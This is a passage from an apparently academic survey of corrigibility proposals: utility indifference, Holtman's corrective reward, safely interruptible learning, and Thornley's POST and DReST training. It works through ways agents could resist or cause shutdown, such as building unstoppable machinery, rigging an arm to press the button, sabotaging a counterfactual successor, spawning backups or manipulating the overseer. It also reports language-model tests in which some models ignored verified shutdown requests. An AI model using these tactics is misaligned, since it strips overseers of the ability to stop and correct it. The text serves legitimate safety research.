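| 10 | matches the history | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | matches the history | 4 | 3 | 3 |

With the fixed compensation, the first agent tries to prevent the button from being pressed, and the second tries to get it pressed. When the compensation matches the history, the compensation falls to 9 or 3 if the agent distracts or alarms anyone. The agent then loses a point by interfering, whether or not anyone presses the button, and gains nothing.

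A final-state objective can't make this distinction if both agents end up in the same final state, switched off in the same room, because it would have to give both the same compensation. But the correction doesn't always require a complete record of the past. It can be a function of the state at the moment of the press if that state shows everything that determines the value of continuing, such as a signed contract or the money in an account.

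Trained agents show the same problem with fixed bonuses. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gave agents in small grid worlds a fixed bonus for accepting changes to their goals. In one world, an agent earned rewards for picking fruit, and picking an unripe one under supervision triggered an update. With a large bonus, the agent often ignored the ripe fruit next to it and went after supervised fruit to get updated. In another world, the agent should have accepted shutdown requests from an authorised source and disabled an unauthorised one, but with either a small or a large bonus it almost never did both.

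### The same history with two scores

The correction also depends on the agent's probabilities. Suppose an agent signs a contract that pays 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Somebody presses the button before the toss, and the agent shuts down. The compensation is 5 if the agent believes the coin is fair, and 9 if it believes heads has a 90% chance. The history is the same in both cases, since nobody tossed the coin, but its score is different.

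So $U$ is not a fixed ranking of histories, even though its formula takes only $a_1$, $o$ and $a_2$ as input. A table of corrections that the designer worked out beforehand would be wrong if somebody swapped the coin or if the agent's beliefs differed from the designer's. An agent that thinks heads has a 90% chance expects 9 from continuing, so a compensation of 5 gives it a reason to resist.

Putting $f$ into the agent's expected utility shows what the correction does. If $p$ is the probability of a press after $a_1$, then

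$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[U; a_1] &= (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a_1] + p\,\big(\mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a_1] + f(a_1)\big) \\ &= \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a_1].\end{aligned}$$

The probability $p$ has dropped out, as intended, so the agent won't give up any utility just to change it. Before the observation, the agent behaves exactly like one that pursues $U_N$ and believes nobody will press the button. But $U_S$ has dropped out too, and the remaining expectation is still conditional on no press. Each of these facts leads to a failure.

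### Machinery that nobody can stop

Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could include a function that halts the machines when somebody presses the button. Suppose this takes a little extra work, so that $U_N$ is 10 with the function and 10.01 without it. If somebody presses the button, $U_S$ is 0 if the machines halt and −1,000 if they carry on.

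| Software | $U_N$ without a press | $U_S$ after a press | Correction $f$ | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can halt | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Machines can't halt | 10.01 | −1,000 | 1,010.01 | 10.01 |

The agent leaves out the halt function to gain 0.01. The correction grows with the damage done after a press, because $f$ subtracts the expected value of $U_S$. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference on AI alignment, concludes that designers should never put a negative sign in front of a utility function. An agent that can rewrite itself has just as little reason to keep its own shutdown function, so the design fails the fourth of the five requirements, which covers successors and subagents.

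This failure is hard to remove because it follows from the design's main success, which is that the agent behaves exactly like a $U_N$ maximiser before a press. A $U_N$ maximiser would take the extra 0.01, so the agent does too. Soares and colleagues conclude that the fourth requirement conflicts with the fifth, which is that the agent should otherwise maximise $U_N$, and they ask how much utility an agent should be willing to give up to remain stoppable.

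### A coin and a small arm

The second failure needs only a coin and a way to reach the button. In Soares and colleagues' example, $U_N$ is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent observes the coin and the button at the same time. If it simply watches, and any press is unrelated to the coin, its expected utility is

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5.$$

The agent could instead build a tiny arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}]$ is 10. If the coin lands tails, the agent shuts down and receives a compensation of 10. Building the arm raises the agent's expected utility from 5 to 10, although the coin still lands tails half the time.

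The agent has caused its own shutdown, which violates the third requirement. The agent would also remove an arm that pressed the button after heads, which violates the second. An agent that couldn't reach its button could commit itself to destructive acts whenever it had bad luck, so that the programmers would press the button.

Arbital describes a related proposal in which the agent treats the chance of a button press as fixed at, say, 25%. If an asteroid is 99% likely to hit the Earth, the agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it only if the asteroid hits. It then behaves as though it had cut the chance of an impact to 25%.

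The agent gains from the arm because $f(a_1)$ averages over both outcomes of the coin flip. Suppose instead that the agent sees the coin land before the arm presses the button, and the correction uses the value of continuing at that point. The compensation is then 10 after heads and 0 after tails. With the arm, the agent averages $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$, the same as without it. The correction therefore has to depend on the path up to the press, including any event that might cause the press.

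But the correction can't simply use what the agent would expect "given no press". With a perfectly reliable arm, "tails and no press" has probability zero, so the average over such cases is zero divided by zero. Armstrong had warned about this division by zero, which was another reason he preferred a quantum event.

### A robot that hands out wristbands

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies a correction at a specific point in the history. In its example, a robot at the door of a concert venue can give a visitor a wristband that says "18 AND OVER", refuse one, or check the visitor's ID. A human later checks 1% of visitors, and the robot gets a penalty for each mistake. In the evening, the robot sells drinks to visitors with wristbands. If it maximises the sum of its rewards for both jobs, it gives everybody a wristband so that it can sell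 more drinks.

All their rewards are functions on histories of observations and actions. When the robot switches from its door reward $R_1$ to its bar reward $R_2$ after history $h$, it receives a one-off corrective reward, which is in essence

$$C(h) = \mathbb{E}[\text{future } R_1 \mid h] - \mathbb{E}[\text{future } R_2 \mid h].$$

Suppose the robot can expect 3 from drinks if a visitor has a wristband and 0 otherwise, and that the door reward pays nothing after the switch. The correction is −3 with a wristband and 0 without one. The expected drinks reward plus the correction is therefore 0 in both cases, so future sales give the robot no reason to hand out wristbands at the door. It gives them only to visitors who look old enough. The correction is already fixed when the robot starts work at the bar, so the robot still earns the most there by serving everyone with a wristband.

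The correction has to depend on whether the robot handed out a wristband. If the correction were −1.5 for every visitor, the robot would still gain 3 by handing out an extra wristband.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a version that rewards the robot for drinks according to whether the visitor *would* have a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. The robot can't influence this counterfactual, so it has nothing to manipulate. But they note that this version doesn't suit a designer who wants people's actual decisions to control the agent, as with an off switch. The corrective reward responds to what people actually do, but it is unstable because an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting it.

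### The car factory

Holtman turns the correction into an ordinary reward per step. His car-factory agent can build ten cars in each of 25 steps. As before, a petrol car earns 2 until people press the stop button and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. People will press the button after step six, but the agent can build one car fewer in a step and use the resources to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without a correction, the agent lobbies for delay if it has any lobbying power, and with enough power it prevents the press.

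Holtman first tried to balance the rewards by hand. With lobbying power at 0.6 steps per action, the lobbying stopped when an electric car earned exactly 2 after the press. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. He then had the agent calculate the balance itself at the moment of the press. In state $x$, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} R_N & \text{if nobody has pressed the button,} \\ R_S + V_N(x) - V_S(x) & \text{if somebody has just pressed it,} \\ R_S & \text{if somebody pressed it earlier.} \end{cases}$$

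$R_N$ and $R_S$ are the rewards before and after the press. $V_N(x)$ is the total discounted reward that an agent with only $R_N$ would earn from $x$ onwards, and $V_S(x)$ is the same for $R_S$. After a press, the agent can still earn $V_S(x)$, and adding $V_N(x) - V_S(x)$ brings its total to $V_N(x)$, the same as if nobody had pressed the button. Neither value is conditional on there being no press, so the formula never divides by zero.

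After a press at the end of step six, the agent loses 10 per step for the remaining 19 steps, so the correction is about 86.5 with Holtman's discount factor of 0.9. After a press at the end of step 16, only nine steps remain and the correction is 61.3. With this correction, the agent built petrol cars for six steps and electric cars from then on, and it never lobbied at any of the power levels Holtman tried.

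The correction must be calculated from the point after the agent's last action. Holtman also simulated a version that started one step earlier, before that action. If the agent lobbied in that step, it also built nine petrol cars, worth 18 under $R_N$ and −18 under $R_S$. The calculation therefore added a bonus of 36 that was unrelated to what the agent lost from the press. At high lobbying power, the agent lobbied for an earlier press to collect the bonus sooner.

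Results from the factory also confirm the analysis of the coin and the arm. Holtman let the agent gamble one step's production for a chance to get 20 cars. If it lost, it got none and an arm pressed the button. With a correction based on Soares and colleagues' formula, the agent gambled at every chance of winning he tried, from 30% to 70%. With Holtman's correction, it gambled at 60% and 70%, was indifferent at 50%, and refused at 30% and 40%.

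### Does the factory agent meet all five requirements?

Holtman claims that his agent meets all five requirements and a sixth he adds, to maintain the equipment needed for a successful shutdown. The proof covers obedience after the press and normal behaviour before it. The other claims rest on simulations, engineering measures and expectations about advanced agents.

Holtman's argument about successors depends on what the agent damages. Suppose $V_N$ is 10, a proper shutdown agent would get 8 after a press, and an agent with a tampered shutdown goal would get only 3 by the original standard. The correction still subtracts 8, because it uses the proper agent's value. Tampering therefore gives a total of $3 + 10 - 8 = 5$, compared with 10 for keeping the goal intact, so the agent has a reason to protect its shutdown goal. Holtman says that Soares and colleagues missed this partly because their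 model places the utility function outside the world, where nothing can alter it.

Damage to the rest of the world, by contrast, doesn't change the total. If the agent builds machinery that nobody can stop, even a proper shutdown agent would earn only 3, so the correction subtracts 3 and the total is still 10. Holtman's basic agent was indifferent between a stoppable and an unstoppable assistant of equal cost. He fixes this with a penalty of 10,000 for any state in which a shutdown agent would earn too little. The fix works only for harm that $R_S$ measures. An unstoppable assistant that builds petrol engines escapes the penalty, because $R_S$ counts only finished cars. For such cases, Holtman relies on his expectation that an advanced agent will want to keep control of its assistants anyway.

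The second and third requirements depend on how many resources it takes to interfere with the button. The agent would press or disable the button if this raised one step's production by 1%. Holtman recommends designing the button so that interference always uses up resources. His claim assumes that $R_N$ contains no separate reason to interfere.

The agent also wastes resources, because it plans as though nobody will ever press the button. In one simulation, it spent step six upgrading its petrol line, although it could predict that someone would press the button at the end of that step. It never used the upgrade.

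The counterfactual in the correction causes another failure. $V_S(x)$ is what a hypothetical agent with reward $R_S$ would earn, and the real agent gains if this value is low. The real agent can therefore build a device that reads its reward function and sabotages electric car production only if that function is $R_S$. Its reward function is actually $R$, so the device activates only in the calculation of $V_S(x)$, where it lowers the value and raises the compensation. In the simulations, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an earlier press. Holtman calls this "virtual self-sabotage" and removes it with a revised correction that gives the hypothetical agent the same reward function in memory as the real one.

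A few months later, Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, extended the method from a stop button to a terminal through which people can upload any new reward function. He proved that the agent always takes the same action as an agent whose present reward function will never change. But he also found that an agent can meet all six requirements and still do some "lobbying for other reasons", because the correction cancels only what the agent would gain or lose from the update itself. Suppose the public debate about petrol cars also determines how much steel the factory receives. An agent that expected to keep its reward function forever would lobby for more steel, so the corrected agent does the same, even if its lobbying delays the update.

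### Learning rules that overlook interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) addresses the problem in the learning rule rather than the objective. A learning agent may learn that it gets interrupted in certain places and start avoiding them, even if nobody gave it the goal of staying switched on.

In their framework, as *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates it, an operator's signal $I$ makes the agent follow an interruption policy with probability $\theta_t$ at time $t$, and its own policy otherwise. The probability grows towards 1, so that the agent eventually responds to every signal, but slowly enough to leave it time to learn. Learning is *safely interruptible* if the policy the agent learns despite the interruptions is, in the long run, optimal for a world without them.

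Whether this holds depends on how the agent estimates the value of a step. Two common learning rules move the estimate towards different targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a').$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the step and $Q(s', a')$ is the estimated value of taking action $a'$ in the next state $s'$. Q-learning uses the best next action, while Sarsa uses the one the agent actually takes. Suppose a robot's short route passes an inspector who sends it back half the time. Going on is worth 10, going back is worth 0, and a detour is worth 8. With no discounting, Sarsa values the short route at 5 and takes the detour. Q-learning values the short route at 10 and keeps taking it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. They also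 prove that safe interruptibility is possible for certain ideal agents that no computer could run.

Q-learning needs no record of the path and no compensation, because it values every state as if the agent will be free to take the best action next. Utility indifference uses a correction to create the same assumption. But Q-learning's approach works only because the algorithm ignores interruptions. Arbital points out that a Q-learner can't represent being interrupted, and that a more general intelligence would probably understand how a shutdown affects its goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that the guarantee applies only to particular algorithms and only in the limit of long training, so it doesn't cover every agent someone might deploy.

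Hudson objects that the method works only if the state leaves out the agent and the shutdown signal, and that Holtman's correction has a similar problem. Holtman's states do contain the signal from the terminal, but his uploaded reward functions can't depend on it, and his proof of indifference requires a terminal shielded from the rest of the world. Hudson's objection therefore applies to the conditions of Holtman's proof, but not to Holtman's description of the world.

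### What indifference leaves open

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, list four conditions under which utility indifference gives people control over a shutdown:

- The agent's pursuit of its normal goal leaves the human *vigilant*, meaning that she asks for a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse for her.
- The agent can still shut down completely, including any subagents, whatever it did earlier.
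- Both a request and the absence of one always have some probability.
- Shutting down never leaves the human worse off than a neutral level.

Even then, the guarantee covers only requests that arise under the agent's policy. The first two conditions also assume much of what a designer wants the method to achieve, since an agent that deceives its owner or builds unstoppable machinery violates them.

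Part of the problem comes from the words "given no press". Soares and colleagues suggested replacing the conditional expectation with a counterfactual one. Jessica Taylor's *causal indifference*, which Carey and Everitt analyse, does this by choosing the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid do(\text{not pressed})] + \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid do(\text{pressed})].$$

The operator $do$ sets the button directly and leaves everything that happened earlier unchanged. In the coin example, the coin stays fair when $do$ holds the button up, so the first term is 5 with or without the arm. The machinery example changes too, because the formula no longer subtracts $U_S$. Machines that can halt score $10 + 0 = 10$, while machines that can't score $10.01 - 1{,}000 = -989.99$.

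Causal indifference gives the agent a reason to prepare for a shutdown but no reason to influence whether it happens. This method also needs no compensation for each path. Arbital records a suspicion that such an agent might still misbehave because it ignores real correlations between the button and other events.

Neither version gives the agent a reason to keep its owner well informed. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, a human wants a shutdown half the time. If the agent manipulates her, she may fail to ask for one when she wants it. The agent's normal reward includes a small bonus for manipulating her, so it does this under both versions. It then obeys whatever she asks, but her average utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if it had shut down. Indifference removes what the agent could gain by changing her request, but it doesn't penalise the agent for changing it, so any bonus is enough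 to make the agent manipulate her.

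## What follows if an agent compares only histories of equal length?

An agent that compares only histories of equal length has no preference between a long history and a short one, so it won't give anything up to make its shutdown come earlier or later. Utility indifference is meant to produce a similar result by compensating the agent for each press of the shutdown button. An agent that compares only histories of equal length needs no compensation, but it may take risks that make an early shutdown likely, and it gives full weight to futures that almost certainly won't happen.

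### Six assumptions and a button

The proposal grew out of a theorem. The philosopher Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the probability of a press, and a press shuts it down at once. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

- *Option Set Independence*: its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other lotteries are available.
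- *Backward Induction*: it predicts what it would choose at the next step and evaluates its present actions accordingly.
- *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation*: it is indifferent between histories that differ only in whether it left the button alone, tried to prevent a press or tried to cause one.
- *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries*: if it is indifferent between two parts of a lottery, it doesn't care how the probability is divided between them.
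- *Transitivity*: its preferences never go in a circle.
- *Better Chances*: it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.

According to the theorem, an agent will reliably try to prevent a button press if it prefers what follows an unpressed button, and to cause one if it prefers what follows a press.

Thornley's lotteries yield whole histories, including the agent's past actions, so the agent could in principle mind having tampered with the button. The third assumption makes it ignore that part of the history. To see where the proof needs this, suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone and 10% if it tries to prevent a press. Write $U_L$ and $P_L$ for what follows an unpressed and a pressed button after leaving it alone, and $U_V$ and $P_V$ for the same after trying to prevent a press. If the agent prefers $U_L$ to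 $P_L$, Better Chances gives

$$0.1\,P_L + 0.9\,U_L \;\succ\; 0.5\,P_L + 0.5\,U_L,$$

where $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The right side is what the agent gets by leaving the button alone. The left side has the odds that come with prevention, but its histories still record that the agent left the button alone. The third and fourth assumptions let the proof replace $P_L$ and $U_L$ on the left with $P_V$ and $U_V$. The left side is then exactly what the agent gets by trying to prevent a press, so it does.

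That replacement fails if the agent's objective penalizes tampering. Suppose an unpressed button is worth 10 and a pressed one is worth 4, and that leaving the button alone yields 7 on average while trying to prevent a press yields 9.4. If the objective subtracts 3 from every history that contains an attempt at prevention, trying yields only 6.4, so the agent leaves the button alone.

Thornley knows that designers could train agents to dislike tampering, but doubts they could rely on it. The dislike might be too weak. If an unpressed button is worth 20 in the same example, leaving it alone averages 12, while preventing the press still averages 15.4 after the penalty. The dislike might also be too narrow. An agent that has learned not to block one person's way to a button might still build a decoy button, make threats or talk people out of pressing the real one. Nobody understands trained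 systems well enough to check whether an agent has learned a general aversion or a list of specific ones.

Another of Thornley's theorems shows how much an agent may give up to prevent shutdown. Take an agent that searches for facts and would rather find 101 at the second step than 50 at the first. If it is also indifferent between stopping after the first step and running for one more step without finding anything, it will give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the second step. The theorem treats histories as equally good if they have the same successes at each step and the same time of shutdown, so it leaves out any aversion to preventing shutdown. It shows what such an aversion would have to outweigh, but doesn't prove that the aversion would fail.

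### What if somebody asks first?

Thorstad objects that these histories leave out the human's request. He gives the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when he asks. The dog prefers to eat it if nobody says anything but prefers to drop it once told to. Thorstad therefore adds to Thornley's model an earlier step at which a human may ask the agent to shut down.

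A request can change the agent's beliefs. Suppose continuing is normally worth 10 and shutting down 4, but the request convinces the agent that continuing has a 10% chance of a disaster worth −100. Continuing is now worth $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 100 = -1$, so the agent prefers to shut down, even if it is still indifferent to its own tampering. The off-switch game relies on the same idea.

A request can also change how the agent ranks histories. An agent that respects people's wishes can rank "she asked me to stop and I blocked the button" below "she asked me to stop and I pressed it", yet be indifferent between blocking and pressing when nobody asked. Such an agent violates Thornley's third assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

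Thorstad is right that the third assumption is a substantial claim about what an agent values. But an agent that minds only disobeying requests still has a reason to prevent them, for instance by hiding its mistakes. A dog that drops things on command may learn to eat them out of sight. Thorstad considers it a large step from "agents won't always do what we want" to "agents will ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe". Whether training produces agents that would ignore such a warning is an empirical question that the theorem can't settle.

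In tests on language models, the way shutdown is requested affects whether they resist it. In the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues described earlier, clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance. Thorstad adds that resistance disappeared in three leading models when researchers explained that a more capable system would replace them. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into recordings of coding work and let the models check the sender's signature. In 63,000 tests of seven models, 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of responses failed to comply on the three sets of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate for a single model, 11.7%, which rose to 47.5% on the same tasks when there was no signature to check. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and carried on anyway, explaining that the task came first. These tests don't reveal which type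 of objective a model has. A model that keeps coding might value finished code, which is a final state, or carrying out its first instruction, which concerns the history. It might also doubt that the request is real. Any of these would lead to the same response, and Biyani and colleagues caution that a model's stated reason doesn't establish its motive. To separate the first two, researchers would need tasks in which a model can reach the same final state by different routes.

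### Having no preference either way

The theorem about the button applies only if the agent prefers one result of a press to the other. Thornley argues that most useful agents would have such a preference. The example is an agent that finds between zero and five facts in either a short or a long history. A useful agent prefers more facts to fewer at each length. Suppose its preferences are also complete, so that whenever it has no preference between two histories, it considers them equally good. If a short history with three facts is as good as a long one with two, it must be worse than a long one with three. Each short history can therefore be equally good as at most one long history. Of the 36 pairs of a short and a long history, at most six are equally good, and in the other 30 or more the agent has a reason to influence the button.

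The solution is to give up completeness. Somebody who can't choose between a job in Oslo and a job in Lisbon may still be unable to choose after the Oslo employer adds ten euros to the salary, because the two jobs were never exactly equal. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* reaches the same conclusion from the behaviour that people want. The agent should spend resources to improve its results while the button is unpressed but nothing to move between any of those results and a pressed button, and no complete ranking produces this pattern.

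Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST). Such an agent has preferences between many pairs of histories in which shutdown comes after the same number of steps, but none between histories in which it comes after different numbers. These histories include the agent's actions. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) defines preferences in terms of behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

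### From POST to ignoring the odds

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between short and long histories would resist shutdown half the time only if each action guaranteed a particular length. A competent agent in the real world never considers any length impossible, so each of its actions is a lottery that gives every length some chance.

The argument then has three steps. First, with some further conditions on lotteries, an agent with no preference between single histories of different lengths also has none between lotteries that have no lengths in common. Second, an agent with no preference between two results shouldn't give something up to make one of them more likely, just as a diner who doesn't mind which of two desserts arrives won't bribe the waiter. Third, the agent therefore chooses one plan over another if it is at least as good at every length and better at one,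 whatever the odds of each length.

The third step covers plans that are better at one length and worse at another. Thornley assumes that the agent satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms when it compares lotteries of a single length $l$, which gives it a utility function for that length. Training also has to fix how much a gain at one length counts against a loss at another. With transitivity and a weak form of independence, it follows that if two plans give some chance to the same finite set of lengths $L$, the agent chooses the one with the higher score, where the score of a plan $X$ is

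$$S(X) = \sum_{l \in L} u_l(X).$$

Here $u_l(X)$ is the expected utility of plan $X$ given that the history has length $l$. An ordinary expected utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of $l$ under $X$. Cullen and colleagues describe the rule above as expected utility maximisation by an agent that takes the probability of each length as fixed.

In this example, a delivery robot's owner will shut it down either at noon or in the evening. The table shows how many parcels the robot would deliver under four plans, with equal weight on both history lengths.

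| Plan | Delivered if shut down at noon | Delivered if shut down in the evening | Chance of reaching the evening | Expected parcels | Sum over both lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deliveries | 4 | 10 | 50% | 7 | 14 |
| Block the off switch, then deliver | 3 | 9 | 90% | 8.4 | 12 |
| Charge the battery, then deliver | 2 | 14 | 50% | 8 | 16 |
| Drive through red lights | 6 | 13 | 5% | 6.35 | 19 |

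A robot that follows Thornley's rule never blocks the switch, unlike one that maximises expected parcels. Blocking would mean one parcel fewer at either history length, and the rule ignores the better odds of a longer history. The robot will still give up immediate gains for later ones, since it prefers charging the battery to making ordinary deliveries.

But the robot's favourite plan is to drive through red lights, although this will almost certainly get it shut down at noon. Thornley accepts that such agents will be reckless in this way. He answers that they also won't resist shutdown, so the owner can switch the robot off and retrain it to count traffic offences against a plan.

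The result also requires resistance to use up resources, such as time or energy. If blocking the switch used none, both plans would score 14 and the robot might choose either. Thornley expects resistance nearly always to use up some time or energy, and suggests that people make it use more. Even then, the robot might take its survival as evidence of its own strength. If it thought that surviving after blocking the switch meant it could deliver 12 parcels by evening, blocking would score $3 + 12 = 15$, more than the 14 for ordinary deliveries.

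The problem with the coin and the small arm from the previous section also arises here. Suppose the afternoon brings 12 parcels if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, for an average of 6. The robot could build an arm that presses the off switch at noon after tails. Reaching the evening would then almost always mean that the coin had landed heads, so the evening figure would rise from 10 to nearly 16. As in Soares and colleagues' formula, the flaw is that the utility is conditional on an event the agent can influence. Thornley expects the resources needed to build such devices to deter most agents, and the devices that need the fewest resources to be easy for people to notice.

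### How much history does the proposal need?

POST depends on the length of each history, which a final state without a clock doesn't show. Suppose a robot judges histories only by their final state, which records only how many parcels it has delivered. The robot should prefer an evening shutdown with 10 parcels delivered to an evening shutdown with 4, so it must prefer the 10-parcel state to the 4-parcel state. But a noon shutdown with 4 parcels delivered also ends in the 4-parcel state. The robot therefore prefers the evening shutdown with 10 parcels to the noon shutdown with 4, which POST forbids because the two histories differ in length.

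Adding a time stamp to the state solves this. "4 parcels at noon" and "4 parcels in the evening" are then different states, and the robot can restrict its comparisons to states with the same time. This is a very small case of state augmentation, since it adds only a clock instead of a record of everything that happened. The robot needs more of the history only if its preferences between histories of equal length depend on it, for example if it prefers not to have smashed a vase.

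However, no utility function over histories reproduces the robot's choices, with or without a clock. Any mixture of "4 parcels at noon" and "10 parcels in the evening" scores 14, whatever the odds. An expected utility maximiser is indifferent to the odds only if both histories have the same utility. Any mixture of "4 parcels at noon" and "9 parcels in the evening" scores 13, so those two histories must also have equal utility. Ten parcels in the evening would then have the same utility as nine, but the robot prefers ten. Thornley's rule takes histories as input but scores a whole plan at once, so it doesn't match any of the objectives defined at the start.

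### When does the history end?

Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the moment the agent receives a particular signal. Under this definition, a car that destroys a robot at noon does not shorten the robot's history. If the signal comes in the evening either way, the robot compares two histories of equal length and has a reason to look before crossing the road.

This definition works less well if the robot can make copies. Suppose it can give up one parcel in the morning to build a backup, which starts working only if the original receives the signal at noon. If the signal to the original ends the history, the robot delivers 3 parcels by noon and the backup delivers 6 more in the afternoon. The total is 9 at either length, so the robot builds the backup for a score of 18, compared with 14 for ordinary deliveries.

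If the history ends only when the last copy stops, a noon shutdown means the backup has stopped too. The backup plan then yields 3 parcels at noon and 9 by evening, for a score of 12, so the robot doesn't build the backup. The second definition is safer, but somebody has to decide what counts as a copy. A successor with different code, or a courier firm the robot hires, might not qualify.

In the discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, a later version of Cullen and colleagues' paper, one respondent concedes that POST alone guarantees nothing about subagents. The respondent notes that exact copies would also be neutral about their own shutdown, and that making a capable copy without that neutrality would probably require new training. The respondent also argues that the agent wouldn't spend resources to hide its attempts to create subagents. These are reasons to expect people to notice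 the copies, but the owner would still have to shut each one down.

### Training with a hidden record

To train such agents, Thornley and his colleagues use a reward called *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories*, or DReST. The agent plays many rounds in environments that look the same to it, and earns less for choosing a length that it has already chosen often. In round $i$, the reward for collecting a coin of value $c$ is

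$$r(c) = \lambda^{\,a - \frac{i-1}{k}} \cdot \frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $a$ is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose this length, $k$ is the number of available lengths, $m$ is the most it could collect at this length, and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. Dividing by $m$ makes the best short round and the best long round equally valuable. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and two lengths, an agent that chose the long history in the first two rounds can earn up to 0.9 in the third round by choosing the long history again, or up to about 1.11 by choosing the short one.

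An agent that remembered the earlier rounds could alternate between lengths. The designer therefore hides those rounds from the agent, which then does best by choosing each length with equal probability and collecting as much as it can. The reward depends on a record of the past, but the method works only if that record stays out of the agent's state, which reverses the usual purpose of state augmentation.

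*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) first used DReST on simple agents that learned to move around a small grid. Cullen and colleagues extended it to neural networks, training them on 976 grids and testing them on 200 new ones. Each grid had coins and a button that delayed shutdown. The agent saw the starting and current layouts and a countdown to shutdown, so its state contained the clock that POST needs.

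*Usefulness* was the share of available coins an agent collected, given the length it chose. *Neutrality* was how evenly it chose between lengths, with 1 for an even split between two. On the test grids, agents trained with two standard algorithms scored about 0.74 for usefulness, and 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality. They were 11% and 18% more useful than agents trained with an ordinary reward, perhaps because random choices kept them from memorising the training grids.

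The later version of *Towards shutdownable agents* applied DReST to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each of 2,048 training prompts offered a good and a bad option at each of two lengths. On new tasks, Qwen's average probability of choosing a long option fell from 99.5% to 48.7%, and Llama's fell from 78.9% to 50.2%. Both models almost always avoided the bad options.

In a harder test of 500 prompts, a model could make a late shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score at every length, much like the robot that blocks its switch. Doing so would raise its expected score. Training cut the average probability of this choice from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The share of prompts on which it was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama.

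This is a large change for models trained only on outcomes that were certain, but Thornley's rule predicts a probability of zero. If Qwen picked options according to its probabilities, it would still interfere in nearly a third of cases. Llama also became reluctant to influence its shutdown even when doing so would have raised its score at every length. It may have learned to leave shutdown alone, which is closer to the aversion that Thornley considered unreliable than to neutrality.

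### What the agent gives up

Thorstad argues that POST makes agents waste opportunities. In his example, a history lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. Suppose it can collect one coin in two steps and 1,000 in five. A neutral agent presses the button half the time and averages 500.5 coins, while an ordinary agent collects 1,000. The neutral agent still gets a perfect usefulness score, because it collects everything available at the length it chose. The loss grows without limit as the number of coins in the long history increases. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that measuring usefulness by expected coins would be closer to the word's everyday meaning, but an agent that maximised expected coins would prefer longer histories.

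Thornley answers worries about random choice by saying that every real action leaves some chance of each history length. This removes the random choice from Thorstad's example but not the loss. Suppose pressing the button costs one coin and raises the chance of a long history from 1% to 99%. If the agent doesn't press, it collects 1 coin in a short history and 1,000 in a long one. Adding these gives a score of 1,001. If it presses, it collects 0 or 999, for a score of 999. The agent therefore doesn't press, and it can expect about 11 coins instead of about 989.

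Whether this is a defect depends on where the time limit came from. If the owner chose it, she wants an agent that doesn't override it, and she can extend it herself when the extra coins are worth having. If the limit is an accident and nobody is there to extend it, the agent misses out on the extra coins without being any safer.

Hudson raises a different problem. The agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were guaranteed. Suppose the delivery robot's owner has ordered a shutdown at noon, and the chance that it will still be running in the evening is one in a million. Under its rule, the robot ignores these odds, so charging the battery still scores 16 and ordinary deliveries 14. It spends the morning preparing for an evening when it will almost certainly be off, and delivers two parcels when it could have delivered four. For the same reason, it might neglect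 a request to spend the morning handing over its work.

This is hard to avoid because Thornley's argument relies on the agent never considering any length impossible, so the one-in-a-million evening always counts. Training can give some lengths less weight, but the weights are fixed in advance and don't fall when an order arrives. His reply to recklessness would also apply here, since the owner can still shut the robot down and retrain it. That is enough if the robot has only wasted a morning, but not if it has done something that can't be undone.

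## Does scoring each action instead of its outcome remove the reason to resist?

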